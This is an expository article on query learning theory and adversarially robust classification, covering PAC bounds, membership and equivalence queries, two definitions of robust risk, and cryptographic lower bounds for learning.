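# Limits of learning by queries, and what they mean for training robust classifiers

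## Learners, oracles and the two meanings of robustness

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which unknown functions an algorithm can learn from data, and how much data and computation it needs. The functions are usually yes-or-no rules, such as whether a picture shows a dog or whether a string of bits satisfies some formula. In the basic model, the learner receives random inputs with their correct labels. In query learning, it can make up an input and request its label, or submit its current guess at the rule and get back an input on which the guess is wrong.

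Adversarial robustness is a younger subject. A classifier can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail when somebody alters an input slightly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) reproduces a picture from 2013 in which a small change to a photograph of a school bus leads a classifier to label it an ostrich. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. A learner might avoid these failures if it could query altered inputs during training, and theorists have used a small set of definitions to work out in some detail when this is possible.

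### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines it as follows. An unknown probability distribution D generates inputs, here mostly strings of n bits, and an unknown function c, the target, labels them. The target belongs to a known concept class. The learner draws m independent examples (x, c(x)) and outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a fresh x from D. The learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every D, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition needs ε because some inputs are too rare to turn up in any reasonable sample, and δ because a sample can be unlucky. It also assumes that training and test inputs come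 from the same D, and an attacker breaks this assumption.

Conjunctions are a good running example. A literal is a bit xᵢ or its negation ¬xᵢ, and a conjunction is an AND of literals. The conjunction x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₅ gives the label 1 exactly when the first and fifth bits are 1 and the second is 0. There are 3^n conjunctions on n bits, since each bit appears plain, negated or not at all.

The standard learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, which no input satisfies. For each positive example (one with label 1), it deletes every literal that the example makes false, because a literal of the target cannot be false where the target is true. It ignores negative examples. If n = 4 and the target is x₁ ∧ x₂, the positive example 1100 removes ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ and x₄, which leaves x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄. A second positive example, 1110, removes ¬x₃. The hypothesis still has one extra literal,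 ¬x₄, which remains until a positive example ending in 1 arrives. Since the learner never deletes a literal of the target, it may reject a positive input but never accepts a negative one.

A short calculation bounds the number of examples. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm), and this falls to δ once

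m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For conjunctions over n bits, ln |H| is about 1.1n. With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 2,290 examples are enough to choose among roughly 5 × 10^47 conjunctions.

### Three costs, and what the guarantee covers

That bound counts only examples. Sample complexity is the number of random examples a learner needs, query complexity the number of oracle calls, and time complexity the number of computing steps. "Efficient" and "feasible" mean polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The three measures can differ widely. Servedio illustrates this with the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. The logarithm of the class's size is polynomial in n, so polynomially many examples determine a good hypothesis, but a brute-force search for that hypothesis takes exponential time. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) points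 out that if one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute and infeasible to invert on average), then some classes have no efficient learner, even with membership queries. A learner that runs for t steps reads at most t examples and makes at most t queries, so a lower bound on examples or queries is also a lower bound on time. A lower bound on time does not imply one on examples.

The guarantee above is for the realizable case, in which some concept in the class fits the labels perfectly. In the agnostic version, the examples (x, y) come from an arbitrary joint distribution, which may be noisy, and the learner's error must be within ε of that of the best concept in the class. The general sample bounds then grow by a factor of 1/ε, which is twentyfold at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

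A proper learner must output a member of the concept class, while an improper learner may output any function that is fast to evaluate. (Without that last condition, a learner could leave all its work until test time and still count as efficient.) In ordinary PAC learning, this distinction hardly affects the number of examples needed but can greatly affect running time. For example, no efficient algorithm properly learns formulas that are an OR of three conjunctions unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers believe. Gourdeau notes that an improper learner can learn these formulas efficiently by outputting an AND of clauses with at most three literals each, a richer class that is easier to search.

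A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every D and distribution-specific if it holds only for a known distribution, such as the uniform one. Knowing the distribution can make a problem look easier than it is. Under uniform inputs, a conjunction of 40 literals is true with probability 2^(−40), so a sample of realistic size will almost certainly contain no positive examples, and the constant function 0 has very low ordinary error. But it may be a poor hypothesis if an attacker can move inputs towards the region where the conjunction is true.

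### Oracles

An oracle is a source of information that the learner can call without knowing how it works. The weakest one here is the random-example oracle, which takes no input and returns a fresh pair (x, c(x)). *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) set out the vocabulary for the others. A membership query, or label query, takes an input x of the learner's choice and returns c(x). An equivalence query takes a hypothesis h and returns "yes" if h equals the target everywhere. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the two differ. The learner does not choose the counterexample and must cope with the least helpful one.

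Conjunctions are easy to learn exactly with either kind of query, with no ε and no reference to D. If the target is monotone, meaning that it contains no negated literals, n membership queries identify it. The all-ones string then has label 1. The learner sets one bit at a time to 0 and requests the label, which drops to 0 precisely when that bit belongs to the target. With equivalence queries, the learner can run the deletion algorithm on counterexamples, even if the target contains negated literals. Every counterexample is a positive input that the hypothesis wrongly rejects. The first deletes n literals and each later one deletes at least one more, so the learner sees at most n + 1 counterexamples.

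Equivalence queries rank above membership queries, but only loosely, because they concern the whole input space rather than a single point. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, recall the example of deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol with a fixed amount of memory. These automata can be learned efficiently with both kinds of query, but equivalence queries alone are not enough, and under cryptographic assumptions neither are membership queries alone.

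Few real teachers could answer an equivalence query, so Angluin tests the hypothesis on random examples instead. For the i-th query, the learner draws (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) examples. If one contradicts the hypothesis, it serves as the counterexample; if none does, the learner takes the answer to be "yes". The chance of accepting a hypothesis with error above ε at step i is at most δ/2^i, so the total chance over all steps is at most δ. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first query requires 106 examples and the tenth requires 231. An algorithm that learns exactly with equivalence queries can therefore be converted into a PAC learner using a modest number of examples. The converse does not hold, because Angluin gives a class for which the number of random examples needed grows linearly in n while the number of equivalence queries needed grows exponentially.

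This substitution has a serious weakness for robustness, because random examples test a hypothesis only on inputs that are likely under D, and an attacker deliberately sends other inputs.

Baum and Lang found in 1992 that when a learning algorithm composed its own membership queries about handwritten characters, the images often looked meaningless to the people labeling them. One response is to allow only local membership queries, which are queries about points within distance λ of some training example.

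### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The bound with ln |H| is useless for an infinite class, so two other measures of richness replace ln |H|. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Any PAC learner for a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε random examples, and Hanneke showed in 2016 that this many also suffice. Conjunctions on n bits have VC dimension n.

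The Littlestone dimension of a class H is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner in online learning. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct one. The adversary picks both inputs and labels, but some concept in the class must fit everything so far. For a finite class, the dimension is at most log₂ |H|, because the learner can predict with the majority of the concepts still consistent with the data, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A class of a thousand concepts therefore allows at most nine mistakes. A counterexample is an input that the learner's hypothesis labels wrongly, so a learner that makes at most M mistakes online needs at most M counterexamples. This requires an oracle that accepts any hypothesis the learner submits, including those outside the class, as majority votes usually are.

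The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, but the gap can be infinite, as it is for thresholds on the real line. The threshold at a gives the label 1 to every x ≥ a. A single point can receive either label, but two points x₁ < x₂ can never receive the labels 1 and 0 in that order, so the VC dimension is 1. If the examples are random, the learner can place its threshold at the smallest positive example, and 93 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If an adversary chooses the inputs, it can keep an interval of thresholds consistent with the labels so far, present the midpoint, and declare the opposite of the learner's prediction correct, which halves the interval. After twenty mistakes the interval has about a millionth of its original length but still contains infinitely many thresholds, so the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely and the Littlestone dimension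 is infinite.

### The attacker and two definitions of robust risk

The attacker considered here acts after training, replacing a test input x with an input z at distance at most ρ, the perturbation budget. On bit strings, distance means Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ, so ρ = 1 lets the attacker flip one bit. For images, a common choice is to let each pixel value change by at most ρ. The ball around x, written B(x), is the set of inputs within distance ρ of x.

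What counts as a successful attack? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use by what the prediction h(z) has to match: the earlier prediction h(x), the correct label of the altered input, c(z), or the correct label of the original input, c(x). The latter two give the risks that matter for query learning. The exact-in-the-ball robust risk is

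R^E(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ],

and the constant-in-the-ball robust risk is

R^C(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ].

At ρ = 0 both risks reduce to the ordinary error. They also agree whenever the target is constant on every ball, so that altering an input within its ball never changes its correct label. This is roughly true of photographs of boats and dogs, but less so of handwritten digits, since, as Gourdeau observes, a few strokes turn some threes into eights. The constant-in-the-ball risk extends to the agnostic setting, with the observed label y in place of c(x), but the exact-in-the-ball risk makes sense only when a target exists.

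A small case shows how far the two can diverge. Let the target be x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, let the inputs be uniform, and let the attacker flip one bit. Only the first three bits matter, and they take eight equally likely values. Suppose the learner has succeeded completely and outputs the target itself. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, since a function never disagrees with itself. For the other risk, consider the value 111: flipping any of the three bits changes the output from 1 to 0. From 110, 101 or 011, flipping the single 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. From the remaining four values one flip cannot reach 111. The attacker therefore wins on four values out of eight, and the perfect hypothesis has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2. The same count for two imperfect hypotheses gives the other rows:

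| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | Exact-in-the-ball risk | Constant-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ (the target) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| constant 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| x₁ ∧ x₂ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Gourdeau proves that, by the constant-in-the-ball measure, the constant function 0 has lower risk than the target itself for every non-constant monotone conjunction under uniform inputs with one flipped bit. For a conjunction of k variables, the target's own risk is (k + 1)/2^k and the constant's is 1/2^k, so the absolute gap shrinks quickly as k grows and is about one percentage point at k = 10. The gap never shrinks for parity functions, which output whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, because flipping one bit in the set always changes the label and the target's own risk is therefore always 1.

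Neither risk bounds the other. If all the probability is on inputs that begin 000 and the attacker can flip three bits, the constant function 0 has constant-in-the-ball risk 0 and exact-in-the-ball risk 1. The first risk is 0 because the function returns the original input's correct label throughout the ball. The second is 1 because the attacker can change the first three bits to 111, where the target is 1.

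The two definitions suit different problems. The constant-in-the-ball risk measures stability and suits problems in which differently labelled inputs lie well apart, while the exact-in-the-ball risk measures fidelity to the target and suits problems with many inputs near the boundary. The word "realizable" causes confusion because, in work on the constant-in-the-ball risk, it means that some concept in the class has robust risk zero, which forces the balls around positive inputs to be disjoint from those around negative ones. The three-variable conjunction under uniform inputs is realizable in the ordinary sense but not in this stricter one.

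### What a label query can add

To compute the exact-in-the-ball loss of h at a training input x, the learner must know c(z) for every z in the ball. The sample gives c(x) but not the values at neighbouring points, and a membership query at z supplies one of them. The constant-in-the-ball loss at x depends on c(x), which the sample gives, and on the values h(z), which the learner can compute because h is its own function. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that local membership queries have no counterpart worth defining for this risk. A label query may still help in the ordinary way, by revealing how the target labels inputs that D could produce later, but the presence of an attacker adds no further reason to make one. Finding the worst z in a large ball can be hard, but the difficulty is computational.

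Conjunctions with a single literal illustrate the contrast. Let the target be either x₁ or x₂, and let D produce only inputs whose first two bits are equal. Both targets give every such input the same label, so no sample of any size can distinguish them. Yet from any of these inputs, the attacker can flip one of the first two bits and reach a point where the targets disagree. The output of h at that point must be wrong for one of the targets, so its exact-in-the-ball risks against the two sum to at least 1, and at least one of those risks is 1/2 or more. Gourdeau and colleagues used this pair in 2019 to show that a class can be learnable with zero ordinary error and still not be robustly learnable from any number of examples. A single membership query on an input that begins 10 identifies the true target. The answer doesn't help under the constant-in-the-ball definition, because the two targets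 agree on every input D can produce and each hypothesis therefore has the same risk against both.

Robust learning is thus difficult for different reasons under the two definitions. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the number of examples is no longer an obstacle, but computation and oracle calls still are. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a number of examples linear in the VC dimension suffices in the realizable case. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, then matched the ordinary PAC rates, up to constant factors, in both the realizable and the agnostic case and for every rule about which alterations the attacker may make. The learners are improper, and have to be, because for some classes of VC dimension 1 every proper learner fails. They also repeatedly call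 an oracle, an idealised training procedure, and in Montasser's analysis the number of calls depends on the dual VC dimension, in which inputs and functions swap roles.

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, learning from random examples alone can fail outright, and queries are the obvious way to get the missing information. But the ball around a single input may hold exponentially many points, and the learner may have no efficient way to use the answers. The question is when a learner that can query its target can obtain a robust classifier with a feasible number of examples and queries and in feasible computing time.

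## Targets that need exponentially many queries

Some limits on query learning come from counting, so they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. If there are exponentially many candidate targets and each answer may rule out only a few of them, the learner needs exponentially many answers, however it chooses its queries.

### One string among 2^n

There are 2^n functions that are 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 everywhere else, and learning one of them amounts to guessing a password. Angluin analysed this class in 1988 with an adversary argument, in which the oracle does not choose a target in advance. It answers 0 to every label query while at least two strings could still be the password. Each answer rules out at most the queried string. If the learner stops while two strings remain possible, its output is wrong for at least one of them. The learner therefore needs 2^n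 − 1 queries in the worst case, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20 and about 10^12 for n = 40.

Random guessing hardly helps. If the password is uniformly random, q different queries find it with probability q/2^n, so a 50% chance of finding it when n = 20 requires 524,288 queries.

Although the class looks artificial, more familiar classes contain it. A conjunction that mentions every bit, plain or negated, is true on exactly one string, so conjunctions in general need 2^n − 1 label queries, while monotone conjunctions, which have no negated bits, need only n. Banning negation does not always remove the difficulty. Angluin takes the formula (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (xₙ ∧ yₙ) and adds one more term, made of a single variable from each pair. The extra term changes the formula's value only on the input that sets exactly that term's variables to 1. There are 2^n possible extra terms, and a label query tests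 at most one of them. With n = 20, a formula of 21 terms on 40 variables again needs more than a million queries.

A single equivalence query with the constant function 0 solves the password problem, because this function differs from the target only on the password, so the counterexample must be the password. But the constant 0 is not in the class. A learner that may propose only members of the class must guess some password w, and if the guess is wrong, the oracle can return w itself as the counterexample. The learner then finds out only that w is not the password. In the worst case, it again needs 2^n − 1 queries, even if it also uses label queries.

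Two numbers explain this jump. The first is the Littlestone dimension L, which is 1 here because a learner that keeps predicting 0 makes only one mistake before it knows the password. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) proves that learning any class takes at least L + 1 equivalence queries if the learner must finish by submitting the target. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019), by Chase and Freitag, shows that the number of queries still depends on L when the learner may submit any function. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no finite number of equivalence queries is enough to learn them.

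The other number is the consistency dimension, which depends on what the learner may propose. It is the smallest c such that every function that agrees with some concept on each set of c inputs is a permitted hypothesis. Chase and Freitag proved that c^L queries suffice. The constant 0 agrees with some password function on any 2^n − 1 inputs, so if the learner may not propose the constant 0, c = 2^n and the bound is 2^n queries. If the learner may propose it, c and the bound both fall to 2. Both bounds are exact for this class.

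These counts assume an adversary that always returns the least helpful counterexample. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) replaces this adversary with one that obeys a symmetry condition, and proves that the expected number of equivalence queries is then on the order of the Littlestone dimension.

### The password automaton

A finite automaton can check a password of n bits with n + 2 states, or 22 states for a 20-bit password. It has one state for each number of correct symbols read, from 0 to n, and a dead state that it enters after any mistake and never leaves. A learner with only membership queries still faces the adversary above, and knowing the number of states in advance does not help the learner. The argument goes back to Angluin's *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (1981).

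This family is easy to learn with equivalence queries, even for a proper learner, because the function that rejects every string is itself a one-state automaton. A learner with both kinds of query can identify every automaton efficiently. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that equivalence queries alone are not enough to do this if every hypothesis must be an automaton. The same paper proves the corresponding result for formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of conjunctions called terms.

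### Approximate fingerprints

The proof needs a family of targets in which no small hypothesis can do what the constant 0 does. Angluin made this precise by defining approximate fingerprints. Let T be a finite set of possible targets, w an input and b a label. The pair (w, b) is an α-approximate fingerprint if fewer than α|T| of the targets give w the label b. When α is small, learning that the target gives w this label leaves only a small fraction of T possible, much as a smudged fingerprint narrows a search to a few suspects.

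Suppose the learner proposes h, and h has an input w for which (w, h(w)) is an α-approximate fingerprint. The oracle answers "no" and returns w. This eliminates only the targets that agree with h on w, and there are fewer than α|T| of them. After i such queries, more than (1 − iα)|T| targets remain. If α is 1/1,000, more than half the targets remain after 500 queries.

A concept class has the approximate fingerprint property if, for each polynomial q, there are sets of targets, each with a description of polynomial size, such that every hypothesis of size up to q(n) has a 1/q(n)-approximate fingerprint on an input of polynomial length. A learner that makes polynomially many queries of polynomial size then fails. If q is larger than twice the bound on the number and size of its queries, at least two targets still fit all the answers after the last query.

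The proof uses the running time only to limit the number and length of the hypotheses the learner submits. The theorem therefore holds even for a learner with unlimited computation between queries. It also needs no unproven assumption, unlike limits derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about satisfiability problems. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI refuted this conjecture.

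### Why small automata have fingerprints

For automata, Angluin built the targets from equality tests. A string of 2n² bits consists of n blocks, each with a left half and a right half of n bits. Each target is defined by one position per block, and it accepts the string if the two halves of every block agree at that block's position. There are n possible positions per block, so there are n^n targets, and each can be recognized by an automaton with 3n² + 2 states.

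Let M be the automaton that the learner proposes. Every target accepts all strings in which the two halves of every block are identical. If M rejects one of these strings, the oracle returns it. Every target disagrees with M on that string, so it rules out none of them.

If M accepts them all, the oracle uses the fact that M has few states. There are 2^n possible left halves, so many of them must lead M to the same state. Two of these, x and y, differ in more than n/4 positions, because there are too few strings closer than that to x to account for them all. Since M is in the same state after reading x or y, and it accepts when x is followed by x, it also accepts when y is followed by x. Making this swap in every block produces a string that M accepts, in which the halves of each block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. A target accepts that string only if the halves agree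 at the target's chosen position in all n blocks, which is true of at most a fraction (3/4)^n of the targets.

At n = 100, the targets have 30,002 states. Counting the strings within distance 25 of a given string shows that the swap works against any hypothesis with up to about 3.5 million states. Each counterexample then eliminates at most a fraction 3.2 × 10^(−13) of the targets, so the learner needs about 3 × 10^12 queries.

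The function that accepts only strings with identical halves is the natural candidate for the role of the constant 0, but an automaton for it needs exponentially many states in n because it has to store an entire half.

### Why short DNF formulas have fingerprints

The DNF proof uses a different weakness of formulas with few terms. Each such formula is either true on some input with few 1s or false on some input with few 0s. If some term contains fewer than √n unnegated variables, setting those to 1 and everything else to 0 makes the formula true. Otherwise every term contains at least √n unnegated variables, so some variable appears unnegated in at least a fraction 1/√n of the terms. Setting that variable to 0 makes those terms false, and the same step works on the terms that are left. After roughly √n · ln t steps, where t is the number of terms, every term is false.

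The targets are monotone formulas with a fixed number of terms, each with the same number of variables. Most of them are false on an input with few 1s and true on an input with few 0s, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis does.

Let n = 10,000, and suppose each target has 10 terms of 4 variables, while the learner may propose formulas of up to 1,000 terms. If the hypothesis is true on an input with fewer than 100 ones, a given term of a random target is true there with probability below 10^(−8), so fewer than one target in ten million agrees with the hypothesis on that input. If the hypothesis is false on an input with at most 688 zeros, a given term is false there with probability at most about 0.25, and all ten are false with probability below 10^(−6). Either way, a counterexample removes less than a millionth of the targets, so the learner needs more than a million queries to find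 the target.

Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues (2018) proved in *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* that a learner that proposes only DNF formulas needs at least 2^(c√(n log n)) queries for targets of polynomial size, for some constant c, where the query count includes the sizes of the hypotheses. Their algorithm matches this bound to within a factor of log n in the exponent. They also proved a trade-off between the length of the hypotheses and the number of queries. A learner whose hypotheses have at most 2^(n/k) terms must make at least n^k queries, for k from 17 up to about √(n/(2 log n)).

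Membership queries can remove this limit for small formulas. According to *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025), learning a k-term DNF formula takes time of order n^k with equivalence queries alone, using an improper method. With both membership and equivalence queries, it takes time polynomial in n and 2^k, which is polynomial in n when k = log n. For the same k, Hellerstein and colleagues show that no polynomial algorithm can learn these formulas from equivalence queries alone if its hypotheses must be DNFs.

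### The cost of restricting the hypothesis

If we count only queries, nearly all of the difficulty comes from the form the hypothesis must take. For the 100^100 automata above, 665 queries are enough if the learner may submit majority votes of the surviving candidates, but a learner that must submit automata of moderate size needs three trillion.

The full majority vote is usually far too large to write down. *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) describes how to approximate it well enough with a vote among polynomially many random survivors. The known method for drawing these survivors uses an NP oracle, which solves any problem in NP in one step. With this oracle, a learner can identify any polynomial-size Boolean circuit using polynomially many equivalence queries, and its hypotheses are also polynomial-size circuits. Any remaining difficulty in learning circuits therefore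 lies in computing time, not in the number of queries.

### When rare inputs count

All these lower bounds concern exact identification. If the learner only has to be right on average over uniform inputs, the constant 0 is a good enough approximation of a password, as it was for long conjunctions. At n = 20, its error is below one in a million.

Other distributions do not make the problem much harder. Suppose the learner outputs the password function if the password appears in its sample and the constant 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples are enough for every n and every distribution, since a password with probability above 0.05 will almost certainly have appeared. A proper learner can instead name any string it has not seen, as Angluin suggests, and a union bound over all strings shows that 739 examples are enough for n = 20. The automaton family is also easy to approximate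 on uniform strings of 2n² bits. A random string passes each of the n equality tests with probability 1/2, so the automaton that rejects everything has error 2^(−n). Angluin notes that the 1990 theorems are therefore not evidence against PAC learning.

The exponential bound for passwords therefore matters only when rare inputs matter, as they do when an attacker can alter inputs. The constant 0 has exact-in-the-ball risk equal to the probability that the password lies within distance ρ of a random input. For n = 20 this is 0.002% at ρ = 1, 2.1% at ρ = 5 and 59% at ρ = 10, while the ordinary error stays below one in a million. To remove the risk, the learner has to find the password, and with label queries alone, this again means searching through 2^n strings. The same difficulty reappears in the robust lower bound for conjunctions. An attacker who did not know the password would face the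 same search, but robust risk includes the error whether or not anyone could find it.

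## Targets that no feasible querier can predict

Finding a password takes many queries because each answer rules out little. A learner can also fail for lack of computing time, even when a few answers nearly determine the target. A class with one function for each 128-bit secret key has 2^128 functions. By the bound for finite classes, about 1,870 random examples are enough to choose a hypothesis with error at most 5%, with 99% confidence. The obvious way to find that hypothesis is to test the keys one by one, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 keys per second. Whether a faster way exists depends on the functions, and cryptographers design functions for which they believe there is none.

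### One-way and pseudorandom functions

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but every polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random n-bit string x has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(x). A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes, since nobody has published a fast algorithm for recovering the primes from their product on ordinary computers.

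Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Servedio explains why hardness results for learning need an assumption of this kind. If P = NP, a fast algorithm can find a small circuit that fits any sample that some small circuit could have labelled, and by the bound for finite classes, this algorithm efficiently learns all polynomial-size circuits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys proofs that even a slightly non-trivial learner with membership queries would yield new lower bounds on circuit size, a major challenge in complexity theory.

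A pseudorandom function family contains one function f_s, from n-bit strings to single bits, for each n-bit key s. Anyone who knows s can compute f_s(x) quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm that does not know s can query a function at any inputs it chooses, and must decide whether the function is f_s for a random s or was drawn uniformly from all 2^(2^n) functions on n bits. The family is pseudorandom if, for every such algorithm, the probability of answering "pseudorandom" differs only negligibly between the two cases. At n = 10, which is far too small for security, the family has at most 1,024 members, while there are about 10^308 functions in all.

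If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to turn a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no fast algorithm can tell from 2n random ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function f_s from G. To compute f_s(x), the algorithm starts with the key s and reads x bit by bit. At each bit, it applies G to the current string and keeps the left half of the result if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It outputs the first bit of the final string. The computation follows one path down a binary tree with 2^n leaves, so it needs only n calls to G.

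The security proof replaces the strings in this tree with truly random ones, level by level, until every leaf is random. A querier's q queries involve at most q positions on each of the n levels, so the proof needs to replace at most nq generator outputs with random strings. If the querier can tell the first tree from the last with advantage α, at least one replacement accounts for at least α/(nq) of that advantage, and the querier can be used to break G.

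### From a predictor to a test

Valiant observed in 1984 that efficient learners cannot predict pseudorandom functions, even with membership queries. Suppose an efficient learner could, after at most q queries and random examples, output a hypothesis h that agrees with f_s on a fresh uniform input with probability at least 1/2 + γ, averaged over the keys s, where γ is at least one over some polynomial in n.

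This learner gives a test that distinguishes f_s from a random function. The test runs the learner and passes its queries to the oracle. It then draws a new random input x, requests its label, and answers "pseudorandom" if the label equals h(x). If the oracle computes f_s, the label equals h(x) with probability at least 1/2 + γ. If the oracle computes a truly random function, the label of any input the learner has not queried is a uniformly random bit independent of h, so it equals h(x) with probability exactly 1/2. The learner has already queried x with probability at most q/2^n, which raises the overall probability of a match to at most 1/2 + q/2^(n+1). The probability that the test answers "pseudorandom" therefore differs between the two cases by at least γ − q/2^(n+1). This difference is not negligible, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

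At n = 128 and a million queries, the correction term is about 10^(−33), so a learner that correctly predicts just 51% of the labels breaks the function. If the test compares h with the oracle on 100,000 fresh inputs and sets the threshold at 50.5% agreement, it gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand runs.

Since every f_s has a polynomial-size circuit, the class of polynomial-size circuits has no efficient learner if one-way functions exist. The proof does not restrict the form of h, so it applies to improper learners. It also applies to learners that use equivalence queries, because random examples can replace those queries. Unlike a password function, f_s is hard to predict even on uniform inputs, where no fast algorithm does noticeably better than random guessing.

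### Decryption as a concept

Polynomial-size circuits are a very rich class, and the result leaves open whether simpler targets are also infeasible to predict. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) used public-key encryption to answer this for several classes. In public-key encryption, a user publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps secret a second key for decrypting them. If each message is a single bit, the decryption function maps every ciphertext to 0 or 1, so it is a concept in the sense of learning theory. With a membership query, the learner asks for the decryption of a ciphertext it has chosen.

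Cryptographers study the same situation as a chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker has the public key and may ask an oracle to decrypt any strings it likes. It then receives an encryption of a random bit and must guess the bit without further calls to the oracle. The system is secure if every polynomial-time attacker guesses correctly with probability at most negligibly above 1/2. By Angluin and Kharitonov's first theorem, no efficient algorithm with membership queries can predict a class that can express the decryption functions of a secure system as concepts of polynomial size.

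The proof turns a learner into an attacker, which answers the learner's requests as follows:

| The learner's step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Makes a membership query on x | Asks the oracle to decrypt x |
| Requests a random labelled example | Tosses a coin for b, encrypts b with the public key, and returns the ciphertext with label b |
| Requests the test input | Requests the challenge and passes it on |
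| Predicts the label | Gives the prediction as its guess at the hidden bit |

The learner faces an ordinary learning problem in which the target is the decryption function and the distribution D consists of encryptions of random bits. The attacker can sample from D because the encryption key is public. With its error parameter set to 1/4, the learner predicts the challenge correctly with probability at least 3/4, far above what security allows.

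Kearns and Valiant had earlier used decryption functions to show that some classes are hard to learn from random examples. Their argument requires only that the encryption be secure against attackers without a decryption oracle, and such encryption may be insecure against attackers who have one. For example, one scheme encrypts by squaring modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. With N = 77, an attacker squares 10 and obtains 23, which has four square roots modulo 77, namely 10, 67, 32 and 45. If the oracle returns 45, the attacker computes 45 − 10 = 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so reveals the secret primes. A root of 32 works in the same way, so each attempt succeeds about half the time.

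Naor and Yung built the first system that resists such attacks. It encrypts the bit twice, under separate keys, and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same bit. Angluin and Kharitonov combined later versions of this system with Kearns and Valiant's methods for expressing decryption in simple classes. Their result holds under any one of three assumptions:

- No fast algorithm can decide which numbers are squares modulo a composite number.
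- No fast algorithm can invert RSA encryption, which raises the message to a fixed power modulo a composite number.
- No fast algorithm can factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

Under any of these assumptions, no efficient learner with membership queries can predict Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of some constant depth, unions or intersections of deterministic finite automata, two-way or nondeterministic automata, or context-free grammars.

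The theorem concerns distribution-free learning, and its proof uses a distribution D over ciphertexts. Kharitonov later proved that Boolean formulas are also hard to learn under uniform inputs. Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026), in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*, widened the range of assumptions by constructing pseudorandom functions that polynomial-size Boolean formulas can compute. One of their constructions relies on the hardness of learning parity with noise, the problem of recovering a hidden parity function from randomly corrupted labels.

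### How expressions and automata differ

Deterministic finite automata are not on the list. They are hard to learn from random examples under the same assumptions, but they are easy to learn with queries because the learner can query inputs that random sampling never produces.

An automaton with polynomially many states can evaluate a Boolean formula if it receives the input string w many times in succession, as www…w, because it can read a different position in each copy. Its output on random examples of this form is therefore as hard to predict as a formula's. But a querier can also submit malformed strings, in which the copies differ, and the automaton's responses help to reveal its states. To prevent this, the target must give a fixed answer to every malformed string. A single small automaton cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot recognise strings with identical halves. An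 intersection of small automata can, with one automaton for each position of w to check that the bit there is the same in every copy. The intersection returns 0 on every malformed string, so the querier learns nothing by submitting one.

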